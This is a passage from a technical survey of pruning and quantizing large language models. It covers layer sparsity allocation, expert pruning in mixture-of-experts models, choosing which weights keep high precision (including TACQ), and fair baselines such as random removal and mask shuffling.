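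Ranking all the model's weights together works badly with Wanda's scores, which are not comparable between layers, although it would automatically give layers different sparsities. At 70% sparsity, ranking them together raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity to 5,016, compared with 80.4 when every layer lost the same share of its weights.

An alternative is to measure each layer's redundancy. Gao and colleagues define this as the share of weights whose Wanda score is no more than five times the layer's average. In a layer of 1,000 weights with 30 above that line, redundancy is 0.97. The idea is that a layer with few outstanding weights can lose more of them. An earlier method called OWL calculates each layer's sparsity from its redundancy in one step. Maximum Redundancy Pruning (MRP) works in stages:

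1. Prune every layer to the same moderate sparsity.
2. Measure the redundancy of each layer in the pruned model.
3. Raise the sparsity of the most redundant layer by a small step, prune again and repeat until the whole model reaches its target.

The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text at 70% sparsity.

| Model and pruning rule | Unpruned | Equal sparsity | OWL | MRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Wanda | 5.47 | 80.40 | 30.47 | 23.54 |
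| Llama-3-8B, Wanda | 6.14 | 121.92 | 90.45 | 63.13 |
| Llama-2-70B, Wanda | 3.12 | 10.61 | 9.02 | 8.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, SparseGPT | 5.47 | 27.52 | 20.51 | 19.19 |
| OPT-6.7B, SparseGPT | 10.13 | 20.45 | 22.48 | 20.83 |

The gains are large mainly where pruning has already ruined the model. At 50% sparsity, OWL improved Llama-2-7B's perplexity under Wanda only from 6.92 to 6.86, and under magnitude pruning it worsened perplexity from 16.03 to 17.72. Gao and colleagues found that the ranking of layers by sensitivity depends partly on the pruning rule, so an allocation that suits one rule may not suit another. They measured redundancy on general text, and a layer that looks redundant there could still be essential to a narrow skill.

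Scoring layers separately also misses how cuts in different layers combine. *TraceNAS* (Malettira, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2026) instead scores complete candidate models, each with its own set of blocks and its own widths for attention and MLP. Within each layer, a Wanda-like score picks the channels to keep. To score a candidate, the program correlates its loss gradient with the original model's in each layer, then sums the correlations, counting layers more heavily if they keep more of their weights. An evolutionary search then recombines the best candidates. The search takes 8.5 hours on one GPU, and the candidates' scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their later accuracy. The score is meant to predict which model will recover best after further training, so it is less relevant to an engineer who will not retrain.

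### Allocating by interpretable features

Gupta (2026), in *Capability-Guided Compression*, proposes using interpretability to set the budget. The method relies on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a part's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can often give such a feature a meaning, such as a topic or a grammatical role. Gupta calculates a "capability density" for each part from three measurements:

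- the share of the dictionary's features that the part uses regularly
- how evenly it uses them
- how far the active features overlap between different kinds of text

The density is the geometric mean of the three measures, so a part must score reasonably well on all of them to have a high density. Parts with high density keep more of their weights, on the reasoning that a part whose features are numerous and spread out has little spare capacity, so pruning will damage it sooner.

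Gupta tested the proposal on the 384 attention heads of GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million weights. Density had a rank correlation of −0.054 with Wanda's importance scores, which Gupta presents as evidence of a new signal. But random scores would also be uncorrelated with Wanda's, so this does not show that density is useful.

Density failed both tests of usefulness. Its rank correlation with the rise in perplexity from ablating each head was −0.077, which is not significantly different from zero and has the opposite sign to the prediction. When Gupta removed half of the output weights across the heads, perplexity rose from 26.68 to 27.57 with equal sparsity and to 27.87 with the density-based allocation. Reversing the allocation, so that the densest heads lost the most, gave 27.86.

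Gupta blames the small model, the use of perplexity and the brief training of the autoencoders, which saw only 65,536 tokens. Any of these could have hidden a real effect. Equal pruning also did so little damage that no allocation could have improved much on it. The larger claims remain untested: that density predicts the sparsity at which a part collapses, that allocating by density preserves reasoning, and that a fuller version with an evolutionary search does better. The theorems behind these claims have only proof sketches, and they assume a link between varied features and vulnerability to pruning that the ablation test did not find.

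### Experts and routing

Many of the largest open models divide each block's MLP into separate networks called experts. For every token, a router scores the experts, selects the top few and combines their outputs:

y = Σ g_j·f_j, summed over the selected experts,

where f_j is the output of expert j and g_j is its gate weight. The selected gate weights usually sum to one. This mixture-of-experts design saves computation, but the hardware must still hold every expert in memory. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, count 116 billion of the 122 billion weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in its experts. Deleting half of them would free about 115 gigabytes.

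Deleting a head replaces its output with zero or a constant, but deleting an expert makes the router send its tokens to another one. Suppose the router scores experts A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1, selects the top two, and weights them in proportion to their scores. A gets a gate weight of 0.6 and B gets 0.4. Without B, the router selects A and C with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The layer loses 0.4 times B's output but gains 0.25 times C's and 0.15 times A's. The damage therefore depends on how closely the added output matches what B contributed.

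An exact score would simulate this rerouting for each expert. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a shortcut that counts only the lost contribution, g_j·‖f_j‖. In four models, the two scores usually agreed on about 95% of the experts to remove, and the lowest agreement was about 85%. The shortcut seems safe for removing a single expert, but both scores measure the change in the layer's output, not the final loss, and neither accounts for removing many experts together.

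REAP, which Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, introduced, averages the same contribution over only the tokens that the router sends to the expert:

S_j = average of g_j·‖f_j‖ over the tokens routed to expert j.

Suppose one expert handles 10 of 1,000 tokens and contributes 5 to each, while another handles 200 and contributes 1 to each. Their total contributions are 50 and 200, so a score based on totals would remove the first expert before the second. REAP scores experts by their average contribution per token handled, which is 5 for the first and 1 for the second, so it keeps the first expert.

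Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion weights. When they used REAP to choose which experts to remove, the model's average score on two coding benchmarks fell only from 63.1% to 62.4%. Removing the least-used experts instead reduced it to 5.6%. But even with REAP, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 78.0% to 64.3%.

The choice of calibration data can matter more than the choice of pruning score. Liu and colleagues pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B using several pruning scores and tested it on EvalPlus, a set of programming problems on which the unpruned model scored 87.1%. The mean activation norm in the table is REAP's formula without the gate weight.

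| Score | 25% removed, C4 | 25% removed, code | 50% removed, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens routed | 0.0% | 86.2% | 70.0% |
| Total activation norm | 0.1% | 86.4% | 84.1% |
| REAP | 59.9% | 85.2% | 83.5% |
| Mean activation norm | 86.8% | 87.1% | 85.0% |

When 25% of the experts were removed, even scoring them by the number of tokens they received preserved coding ability if the calibration data was code. With web text, the same score destroyed that ability, presumably because few tokens were routed to the experts that matter for code. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over the routed tokens and ignoring gate weights when the future task is unknown, but including both frequency and gate weight in the score when it is known. The second recommendation is less certain because the best score varied between models.

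### Choosing experts as a set

REAP scores each expert separately, although a typical model uses eight at once. Tseng and colleagues extend REAP with HOPE, which builds a matrix F whose entry F_ij is the average product of the contributions of experts i and j over the tokens that use both. HOPE then searches for the set of experts to remove whose entries in F, including those for pairs, have the smallest sum.

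Suppose experts A and B always process the same tokens and each contribute 1, while expert C processes other tokens and contributes 1.1. REAP would remove A and B, which have the lowest scores. HOPE gives removing that pair a penalty of 1 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, and removing A and C a penalty of 1 + 1.21 = 2.21, so it removes A and C instead.

In the model that Tseng and colleagues examined, the entries for pairs of experts averaged 33% of the size of those for single experts. With half the experts removed, HOPE had an average rank of 1.58 among five methods, compared with 2.42 for REAP, and it beat REAP by an average of 2.8 points on a benchmark of realistic software tasks. But it came first in only 39% of all settings. HOPE multiplies the sizes of the experts' outputs but ignores their directions, so it treats two experts whose outputs cancel as if they reinforced each other.

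*Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos et al., 2026) does account for direction. Its method, OptEP, gives each expert a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the numbers together so that the remaining mixture reproduces the layer's original output. This lowers the numbers of experts that duplicate others and raises those of experts that supply something different. OptEP then keeps the experts with the largest numbers. An exhaustive search for the best 32 of 128 experts would have to test about 10³⁰ sets per layer.

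OptEP beat the best earlier method by up to 15.05 points on Qwen3-30B-A3B. That result includes a second stage that adjusts the remaining experts' weights, so the gain does not come from selection alone. OptEP also selects experts in each layer independently, using inputs from the unpruned model. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) instead applies REAP one layer at a time, calibrating each layer on the outputs of the layers already pruned.

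Pruning can also remove individual neurons within experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that the neurons important to a subject are spread unevenly across experts. Its method ranks the neurons of all the experts in a layer together, so one expert may keep most of its neurons and another very few. *TENP* (2026) adds a measure of how much an expert changes the direction of its input, applying the idea behind cosine similarity to single experts.

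REAP, HOPE and OptEP share the weakness that Hinostroza and colleagues identified in cosine similarity. They measure changes at the layer's output, so they can miss a small contribution that later layers amplify. Direct ablation would detect such a contribution, but ablating each of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts on 128 examples would take 786,432 forward passes, compared with 4,096 for the 32 blocks of Llama-3-8B.

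## Choosing which weights keep high precision

An engineer who quantizes a model can keep a few weights at 16 bits, which makes the model only a little larger. The importance score used to choose them has to predict the harm from rounding a weight, which can differ greatly from the harm of deleting it.

### Rounding to a grid

At 2 bits, the grid has four allowed values, or gridlines, and at 3 bits it has eight. Each row of a weight matrix usually has its own grid, which runs from the row's smallest weight to its largest. Simple rounding moves each weight to the nearest gridline, so the largest possible error is half the spacing between gridlines.

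One unusually large weight can therefore make rounding coarser for its whole row. Suppose a row has one weight of 1 and all its others lie between −0.1 and 0.1. At 3 bits the spacing is 1.1/7, or about 0.16, so the small weights all round to two or three gridlines. Without the large weight, the spacing would be about 0.03. Such rows are common. In *SqueezeLLM*, Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2023) found that about 99.9% of the weights in LLaMA-7B's layers lie within roughly a tenth of the full range.

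Many methods give each group of about 128 neighbouring weights its own grid, so that a large weight affects only its group. Storing a 16-bit spacing for each group of 128 adds 0.125 bits per weight.

### GPTQ's compensating updates

GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) introduced, uses the same column-by-column procedure as SparseGPT. After rounding weight w_q to Q(w_q), it shifts the remaining weights in the row by

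δ = −((w_q − Q(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq) · (column q of H⁻¹),

where H is XXᵀ for the inputs whose weights it has not yet rounded. This is Optimal Brain Surgeon's update with the rounding error in place of the whole weight.

Suppose a unit computes 0.7·x₁ + 0.7·x₂ and the gridlines are 0, 0.5 and 1. Each input has an average square of 1, and their product averages 0.9. Simple rounding moves both weights down to 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.152. GPTQ rounds the weight on x₁ to 0.5 and raises the weight on x₂ by 0.9 × 0.2, to 0.88. That weight then rounds up to 1, and the error falls to 0.022. GPTQ moves the weight on x₂ further than simple rounding does, but the two errors nearly cancel.

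At each step, an earlier method rounded the weight whose rounding would do the least damage. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works almost as well in large layers, probably because the earlier method leaves the most damaging weights until the end, when few unrounded weights remain that can be adjusted to compensate. As in SparseGPT, a fixed order lets all rows share the same matrix calculations.

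### Keeping a few weights at 16 bits

A weight that stays at 16 bits usually needs a 16-bit column number as well, for a total of 32 bits. If a share r of the weights stays at 16 bits and the others take N bits, the average is

N + (32 − N)·r bits per weight.

At 2 bits, exempting 0.35% of the weights raises the average to about 2.1 bits. In Llama-3-8B, that share is about 24 million weights.

Exempting a small fraction of the weights from quantization can greatly improve the compressed model. Kim and colleagues quantized Llama-2-13B to 2 bits and measured a perplexity of 61.25 on Wikipedia text. Exempting 0.1% of the weights reduced it to 7.91, but the benefit soon levels off, and exempting 0.45% reduced it only to 7.43. Plain quantization with more bits can also work better at nearly the same model size. For Llama-2-7B, 3-bit quantization with 1.5% of the weights exempted takes 3.98 bits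 per weight on average and gave a perplexity of 5.81, while plain 4-bit quantization takes 4.04 bits and gave 5.62.

Keeping scattered weights at high precision also slows the model down, though a well-written program can limit the delay. Kim and colleagues timed LLaMA-7B generating 128 tokens on one GPU. It took 3.2 seconds at 16 bits and 1.5 seconds at 3 bits. With 0.45% of the weights kept at high precision, the 3-bit model took 3.9 seconds using a standard sparse-matrix program but 1.7 seconds using their own.

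### Rounding distance and sensitivity

The Taylor series behind Optimal Brain Damage also covers rounding, which changes a weight by Q(w) − w instead of −w. The estimated harm is

ΔL ≈ g·(Q(w) − w) + ½·H·(Q(w) − w)²,

where g is the slope of the loss and H is now its curvature with respect to this one weight. Both terms are zero for a weight that already lies on a gridline, however sensitive the loss is to it. They are also zero for a weight that moves a long way but has no effect on the loss. A score for deletion would misjudge a large, sensitive weight that rounding barely moves.

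Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues (2023), in *SpQR*, include the rounding distance in their score:

s = (w − Q(w))² / (2·[(XXᵀ)⁻¹]_jj), for a weight on input j.

A weight scores high if rounding changes it a lot, its input is large, and the weights on correlated inputs cannot make up for the error. In some matrices, 1% of the weights caused more than 75% of the total error. SpQR keeps about 1% of the weights at 16 bits. Like GPTQ, it measures error only at the layer's own output.

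SqueezeLLM uses the final loss instead. Like Optimal Brain Damage, it drops the slope term. It approximates the curvature by the average squared gradient F, which gives F·(w − Q(w))², and uses this formula to place the grid values close to the most sensitive weights instead of spacing them evenly. For 3-bit LLaMA-7B, perplexity on web text was 28.26 with rounding to an even grid, 18.08 with a grid fitted to the weights alone, and 7.75 with a grid also fitted to sensitivity. The unquantized model's perplexity was 7.08.

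SqueezeLLM exempts the 0.05% of weights with the highest F and the 0.4% with the most extreme values, without considering how far rounding would move each weight. Exempting only the high-F weights reduced perplexity from 18.08 to 8.10, even with a grid fitted without regard to sensitivity. When Kim and colleagues fitted the grid to preserve each layer's output instead of the final loss, perplexity was up to about 0.3 worse. This is direct evidence for measuring harm at the model's output, although the gain is much smaller than the gain from exempting the high-F weights.

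*SliM-LLM* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) sets precision for whole groups of 128 neighbouring columns, so it doesn't need a list of the positions of individual high-precision weights. It scores each group by averaging a deletion score like SparseGPT's over the group's weights. For a target of 2 bits, the highest-scoring groups get 3 bits, an equal number of the lowest-scoring groups get 1 bit, and the rest get 2. A search chooses how many groups to change by comparing the layer's output before and after quantization. Grouping works because high-scoring weights cluster in columns with unusually large inputs, but an isolated important weight in an otherwise unimportant group gets no extra bits.

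### Task-Circuit Quantization

Xiao and colleagues designed Task-Circuit Quantization (TACQ) to combine rounding distance with the effect on the loss for a chosen task. They apply attribution patching to weights instead of activations. The prompt stays the same, and the substitute values come from a fully quantized copy of the model, which they treat as the corrupted version. The estimated harm from rounding one weight is then

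|∂L/∂w| · |Q(w) − w|.

This is the size of the slope term in the Taylor series above. Xiao and colleagues multiply it by the size of the weight to get the full score:

|w| · |∂L/∂w| · |Q(w) − w|.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Quantize every weight with GPTQ, calibrating on examples of the task, and record each weight's new value.
2. Run the examples through the original model, compute the gradient of the loss for every weight, and average the scores over the examples.
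3. Select the highest-scoring weights, usually about 0.35% of the total.
4. Set the selected weights to zero, quantize the others with GPTQ, and put the selected weights back at 16 bits.

The recorded values include GPTQ's compensating updates. In the two-weight example above, GPTQ moved one weight from 0.7 to 1 to offset an error in the other. TACQ scores each weight as if the others stayed at their original values, so it would count this change of 0.3 as harmful, although it made the unit's output more accurate.

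Xiao and colleagues include the extra factor |w| because a weight close to a gridline gets a score near zero even if the model depends on it. The recorded value is also only an estimate, since exempting other weights changes the result of GPTQ. The concern is reasonable, but multiplying by |w| does not fix it, because a score near zero stays near zero. The factor only raises the scores of large weights relative to small ones, and the full score no longer estimates a change in the loss.

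### An example with three gridlines

Suppose the gridlines are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the engineer can keep one of two weights at 16 bits.

| Weight | Gradient | Rounded value | Rounding change | Gradient × weight | Gradient × rounding change | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 2.60 | 0.10 | 0.052 |
| 0.74 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.178 |

Gradient times weight is higher for the 0.52 weight than for the 0.74 weight, because deleting it would do more harm. But rounding hardly changes the 0.52 weight, so rounding the 0.74 weight does more damage (0.24 compared with 0.10). The full score also gives the 0.74 weight priority for high precision, and by a wider margin, because it is the larger weight.

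A small shift in the grid can reverse this result. Suppose exempting a large weight elsewhere in the row changes the gridlines to 0, 0.46 and 0.92. The weight of 0.52 now moves by 0.06 to 0.46, for an estimated harm of 0.30, while the weight of 0.74 moves by 0.18 to 0.92, for an estimated harm of 0.18. Gradient times weight does not depend on the grid, so such errors in the recorded values do not affect it.

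### Accuracy at 2 and 3 bits

Xiao and colleagues compared TACQ with the other methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, calibrating each method on the task used to test it. The table shows averages over three draws of calibration data.

| Method | Average bits | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 16 | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| GPTQ | 2.00 | 2.9% | 26.8% |
| SqueezeLLM | 2.15 | 2.1% | 26.3% |
| SpQR | 2.14 | 1.2% | 25.9% |
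| SliM-LLM | 2.125 | 20.1% | 34.8% |
| TACQ | 2.10 | 36.1% | 49.2% |
| GPTQ | 3.00 | 52.0% | 56.3% |
| SqueezeLLM | 3.15 | 50.0% | 59.7% |
| SpQR | 3.14 | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| SliM-LLM | 3.125 | 66.2% | 62.0% |
| TACQ | 3.12 | 67.1% | 63.3% |

At about 2 bits, TACQ led the next-best method by 16 points on GSM8K and 14 on MMLU. On Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries, it scored 21.9%, while no other method exceeded 0.2%. At 3 bits, its lead over SliM-LLM was mostly one or two points, and its 0.8-point lead on GSM8K was smaller than the variation between runs, which was 1.6 points for TACQ and 2.2 for SliM-LLM.

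The pattern was the same on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where TACQ led SliM-LLM on GSM8K by 17 points at 2 bits and 2 points at 3 bits. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 2.1 bits, TACQ scored 72.5% on MMLU, compared with 62.5% for SliM-LLM and 82.5% without quantization. The unquantized 7B model scored 73.9%, so the compressed 32B model has about the same MMLU accuracy in a little over half the memory.

Some of the baselines were at a disadvantage at 2 bits. SpQR gives every 16 weights their own grid, which adds 0.625 bits per weight before it keeps any at high precision. To stay near 2 bits in total, Xiao and colleagues had to run it with only 1 bit for ordinary weights. In a fairer test, they used groups of 16 for both SpQR and TACQ, and TACQ still did better on GSM8K. SqueezeLLM's failure is harder to explain. Xiao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 195 on Wikipedia text with the base version of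 Llama-3-8B at 2.15 bits, while Kim and colleagues reported 7.43 for Llama-2-13B at 2.22 bits. Llama 3 may be harder to quantize, but the gap is very large.

### Where TACQ's gain comes from

These methods differ in their grids and group sizes as well as in how they choose weights. Xiao and colleagues isolated the effect of that choice by changing only the score in their own procedure and measuring MMLU accuracy.

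| Score | 2 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 32.98% | 59.79% |
| Gradient, signs kept | 34.23% | 61.74% |
| Squared gradient (Fisher) | 41.80% | 62.20% |
| Absolute gradient | 42.70% | 62.09% |
| Gradient × rounding change | 47.75% | 63.22% |
| Gradient × weight | 47.86% | 63.25% |
| Full score | 49.19% | 63.90% |

At 2 bits, selecting weights by the full score did 16.2 points better than selecting them by magnitude. Gradient times weight, a pruning criterion much older than circuit discovery, accounts for 14.9 of those points, and adding the rounding change accounts for the other 1.3. At 3 bits, adding the rounding change gained 0.65 points, which may be noise, since the full score reached 63.90% in this comparison but averaged 63.28% in the main experiment.

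The score taken directly from attribution patching, gradient times rounding change, did no better than gradient times weight. According to Xiao and colleagues, the likely reason is that zero is always a gridline and most weights lie close to it. If a weight rounds to zero, its rounding change equals its size, so the two scores are identical. With only four gridlines per row, a large share of the weights probably round to zero.

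At 2 bits, gradients lost most of their usefulness for selecting weights when their signs were kept, because positive and negative gradients from different examples cancel. Absolute and squared gradients gave similar results, which suggests that selecting weights with SqueezeLLM's full formula, F·(w − Q(w))², would work about as well as using the gradient times the rounding change. However, the comparison tested the squared gradient without the rounding term, so it does not show whether TACQ's first-order score beats a second-order one.

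All of these tests measure the accuracy of the finished model. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the scores with the rise in loss from rounding individual weights or groups, so their experiments do not show that the scores predict the harm from rounding. A score could also succeed because exempting the largest weights can narrow the range of a row's grid, so that the row's other weights are rounded more accurately. Both gradient times weight and the full score favour large weights, so part of their advantage could come from this side effect.

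An engineer could tell the two explanations apart by keeping the grid fixed, rounding groups of weights from each score band, and measuring the loss, as in the ablation check for pruning.

### Replication and scoring whole layers

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, reran TACQ and obtained almost the same results on Llama-3-8B. They measured 36.6% on GSM8K and 49.3% on MMLU at about 2 bits, and 68.3% and 63.6% at about 3 bits. Their figures for Qwen2.5-7B were close to the originals or slightly higher. The rerun supports the reported accuracy, but they did not test the scores against measured harm either.

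TASA chooses how many bits to give each layer by directly measuring the harm from quantizing it. It quantizes one layer at a time to 3, 4 or 8 bits, keeps the others at 16 bits, and records the rise in perplexity and in the loss on GSM8K. For Llama-3-8B, this takes 96 tests and about 43 minutes. TASA then finds the allocation with the smallest total harm for a given average number of bits, with GSM8K weighted at 0.7 and perplexity at 0.3.

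Ranking the layers by each kind of harm gave different results. In Llama-3-8B, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.08, and their eight most sensitive layers had only two in common, the number expected by chance. The table compares ways of allocating an average of 3.5 bits, all calibrated on Wikipedia text. The last column is average accuracy on seven tasks.

| Layers that get more bits | GSM8K | Seven tasks |
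|---|---|---|
| Those with the most harm to GSM8K and perplexity | 33.7% | 66.8% |
| Random layers (three draws) | 30.6% | 65.4% |
| Those with the most harm to perplexity | 23.1% | 63.3% |
| None, all layers equal | 23.3% | 61.8% |

Choosing layers by perplexity alone gave worse results than choosing them at random. Taking the task into account as well beat random choice by only 3.1 points on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues emphasize a larger gain of 23.1 points over the perplexity rule, but they calibrated their method on a mixture of maths and Wikipedia text and the perplexity rule on Wikipedia text alone. Switching to the mixture raised GSM8K accuracy by 12.5 points with their allocation and 16.2 points with equal bits for every layer, so the calibration text mattered more than the allocation.

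Other methods also score larger parts of the model. *You Had One Job* (LeVi, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's internal vectors on unlabelled task prompts to decide which layers get more bits. *ActQuant* (2026), which quantizes models that control robots, warns against adding up the errors of separate weight matrices. Minimizing the sum can leave one very large error in exchange for many small reductions elsewhere, and that error can make the robot fail at its task. TASA minimizes a sum of this kind, so an engineer who uses it should also test the finished model.

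Better encodings have reduced the accuracy loss that keeping some weights at high precision is meant to prevent. Trellis codes encode a run of weights together instead of rounding each one to a fixed grid. *CurveTQ* (2026) reports an average benchmark score of 65.4 at 2.29 bits with such a code and 64.9 at 2 bits with an earlier one called QTIP, compared with 68.7 at 16 bits. Xiao and colleagues measured TACQ's large 2-bit gains on top of GPTQ, which alone left the model scoring at chance on MMLU. Trellis codes lose much less accuracy to begin with, so a good choice of weights can recover much less.

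## Comparing importance scores fairly

A paper that introduces an importance score often changes other things too, such as the calibration text or how it adjusts the remaining weights. Readers can credit a gain to the score only if every method in the comparison removes the same share of the same kind of unit, uses the same calibration examples and adjusts the remaining weights in the same way. The controls should include magnitude pruning, Wanda and random removal.

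### Weight updates and budgets

The usual comparison between Wanda and SparseGPT mixes the choice of weights with their repair, because SparseGPT also adjusts the weights it keeps. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* by pruning models to the 2:4 pattern with three different rules and then repairing each model in the same way. The repair, called local reconstruction, trains the remaining weights one transformer block at a time until each block's output is close to the original. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of general questions.

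| Model | Repair | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | No | 33.28% | 36.76% | 38.53% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Yes | 39.25% | 43.08% | 42.85% |
| Llama-2-7B | No | 47.47% | 48.61% | 51.57% |
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 49.02% | 52.36% | 52.97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 41.23% | 59.18% | 60.81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 61.52% | 61.52% | 61.63% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 51.07% | 69.31% | 69.20% |
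| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 69.03% | 69.94% | 69.44% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the repair cut SparseGPT's lead over magnitude from 19.6 points to 0.1. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the pruning rule becomes secondary in large models. However, magnitude stayed 4 points behind on Llama-2-7B. They also calibrated on web text and tested general ability, so a narrow capability might still depend on the rule. Even so, a new score that beats Wanda only before repair may have little practical value.

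Comparing scoring rules under identical settings can also be unfair. Without weight updates, Wanda works best when it ranks weights within each row. *Fast and Effective Weight Update for Pruned Large Language Models* (2024) reports that with updates, ranking Wanda's scores across the whole layer works slightly better. Each rule should therefore use the grouping that works best for it, chosen with the same number of trials on development data.

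The gap between two pruning rules depends heavily on the sparsity at which they are compared. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 6.31 with Wanda and 6.09 with SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, and 60.12 and 15.89 at 70%. The gap is much larger at 70%, but by then Wanda's model is useless and SparseGPT's is badly damaged. A comparison is most useful at the sparsity planned for release, with a few levels on either side to show the trend.

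An engineer should also rerun the baselines instead of copying published results. For Wanda on Llama-2-7B at 50% sparsity, Sun and colleagues measured a perplexity of 6.42, and Hatefi and colleagues measured 6.94. With the 6.31 above, these results cover a range of 0.63, almost three times the gap between Wanda and SparseGPT. They probably differ because the papers split the test text into segments of different lengths. *PALS* (2026), a method that gives layers different sparsities, lowered the same model's perplexity from 12.92 to 10.96 at 50% sparsity. Plain Wanda would have done better than either of those results, unless the test text in *PALS* was much harder.

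### Random removal

Removing parts at random shows how much damage a cut of a given size does without any importance score. This baseline is sometimes surprisingly hard to beat. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scored GPT-2's attention heads with a method that includes interactions between pairs. When up to 12% of the heads were removed, random choices occasionally gave lower perplexity than the method's choices. In *PALS*, layer budgets based on gradients did worse than random ones.

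Removing heads by weight magnitude cannot replace removing random heads as a control. When Mishra removed 40 heads from the distilled 1.5B model by the size of their weights, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63% to 1.2%, while removing 40 by chain-of-thought scores roughly halved it. This shows that the causal score does not simply measure magnitude. But removing heads by magnitude may reduce accuracy more than removing them at random, and Mishra did not test random sets.

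Comparing the chosen set with more random sets makes a lucky win less likely. A set chosen by a worthless score has a 1 in 3 chance of beating two random sets, but only a 1 in 20 chance of beating all nineteen if nineteen are drawn. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) used only two random sets per comparison, but its chosen neurons won in every model and at every pruning level, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

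A random set can also differ from the chosen one in ways unrelated to the score, such as containing larger weights or more weights from a sensitive layer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a stricter control for a set of 1,000 weights. It sorts the weights of each matrix into ten bins by size and randomly draws as many other weights from each bin as were chosen from it. Any remaining difference in damage must then come from which weights were chosen within each bin.

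### Shuffling the mask

A score that ranks weights across a whole model determines both how many weights each layer loses and which ones. To separate these two effects, a researcher can remove the same number of weights from each layer but choose them at random. If the randomly pruned model does as well as the original pruned one, using the score to choose weights within each layer added nothing.

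In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers pruned before training. They used four scores, including SNIP, the absolute value of gradient times weight. Shuffling the mask did not lower accuracy after training for any of the four, and sometimes raised it. For GraSP, a score meant to preserve gradient flow, even deleting the highest-ranked weights did not change accuracy.

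Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, independently found the same for SNIP, GraSP and a third method. Accuracy also stayed about the same when they computed the scores from scrambled images with random labels. They then used a simple formula to set the share of weights to keep in each layer, and chose those weights at random. With 95% of its weights removed, a ResNet-32 pruned this way classified 91.60% of small photographs correctly, compared with 91.20% to 91.80% for the three scored methods.

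The useful output of these methods was only a list of layer sparsities, although they had seemed to find important connections. *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) offers an explanation. Shuffling hardly changed the distribution of the remaining weights in each layer. Before training, the weights in a layer are random numbers from one distribution, and no particular weight has a specific function yet.

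The result does not carry over directly to compression, which starts from a trained model. When Frankle and colleagues pruned trained networks by magnitude, shuffling the mask lowered accuracy. The later in training they applied SNIP, the more shuffling its mask hurt accuracy. Su and colleagues tried a milder change on a trained ResNet-32 at 95% sparsity, keeping the mask but shuffling the values of the remaining weights within each layer. After retraining, accuracy was 91.29%, compared with 93.02% without shuffling. Shuffling can also hurt masks chosen early in training if the method chooses weights as a set. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) learns a probability of keeping each weight, and its masks clearly beat shuffled versions in a small image network.

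Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) ran the closest early test for language models in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. They pruned BERT, an older model that classifies text, on nine tasks with five seeds each. After they restored the original weights and fine-tuned again, random sets of heads and MLP blocks mostly did as well as the chosen sets, but random sets of single weights did worse than sets chosen by magnitude. The kept sets usually covered more than half the model, so a random set of heads included many of the chosen ones. The chosen heads varied greatly with the seed. *DRPruning* (2024) reports similar behaviour in Llama-2, where different seeds produced different masks but no significant difference in perplexity.

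Both experiments include further training, which can hide a bad choice of weights. No one seems to have published a plain mask shuffle on a recent large language model pruned without retraining. For Wanda, which removes the same share of weights from every row, shuffling the mask within rows is the same as random pruning. The test would be more informative for whole-model rankings such as CAP's, where the score also determines how many weights each layer keeps.

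### Perplexity and accuracy

Mishra also recorded the loss on reasoning text when comparing scoring targets. On the distilled 1.5B model, the loss results agreed with the accuracy results. Pruning by the answer scores instead of the chain-of-thought scores raised the loss by 3.18, which multiplies perplexity by 24.

On the ordinary 7B model, accuracy was 20.5 points lower with the answer scores, but the loss on reasoning text was also 0.35 lower, so someone who looked only at perplexity would have picked the model that solved fewer problems. Mishra reports this disagreement between accuracy and loss for both 7B models, but on the distilled one the answer scores did slightly better on both measures. The evidence therefore comes from one model, and the accuracy gap on that model is uncertain.

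Such disagreement is plausible because perplexity is measured on text that is already correct, while accuracy depends on text the model writes itself, where one early mistake can ruin the rest. If a 200-token solution needs every token to be right, a model with a 99.9% chance of getting each token right succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 37% for a model with a 99.5% chance.

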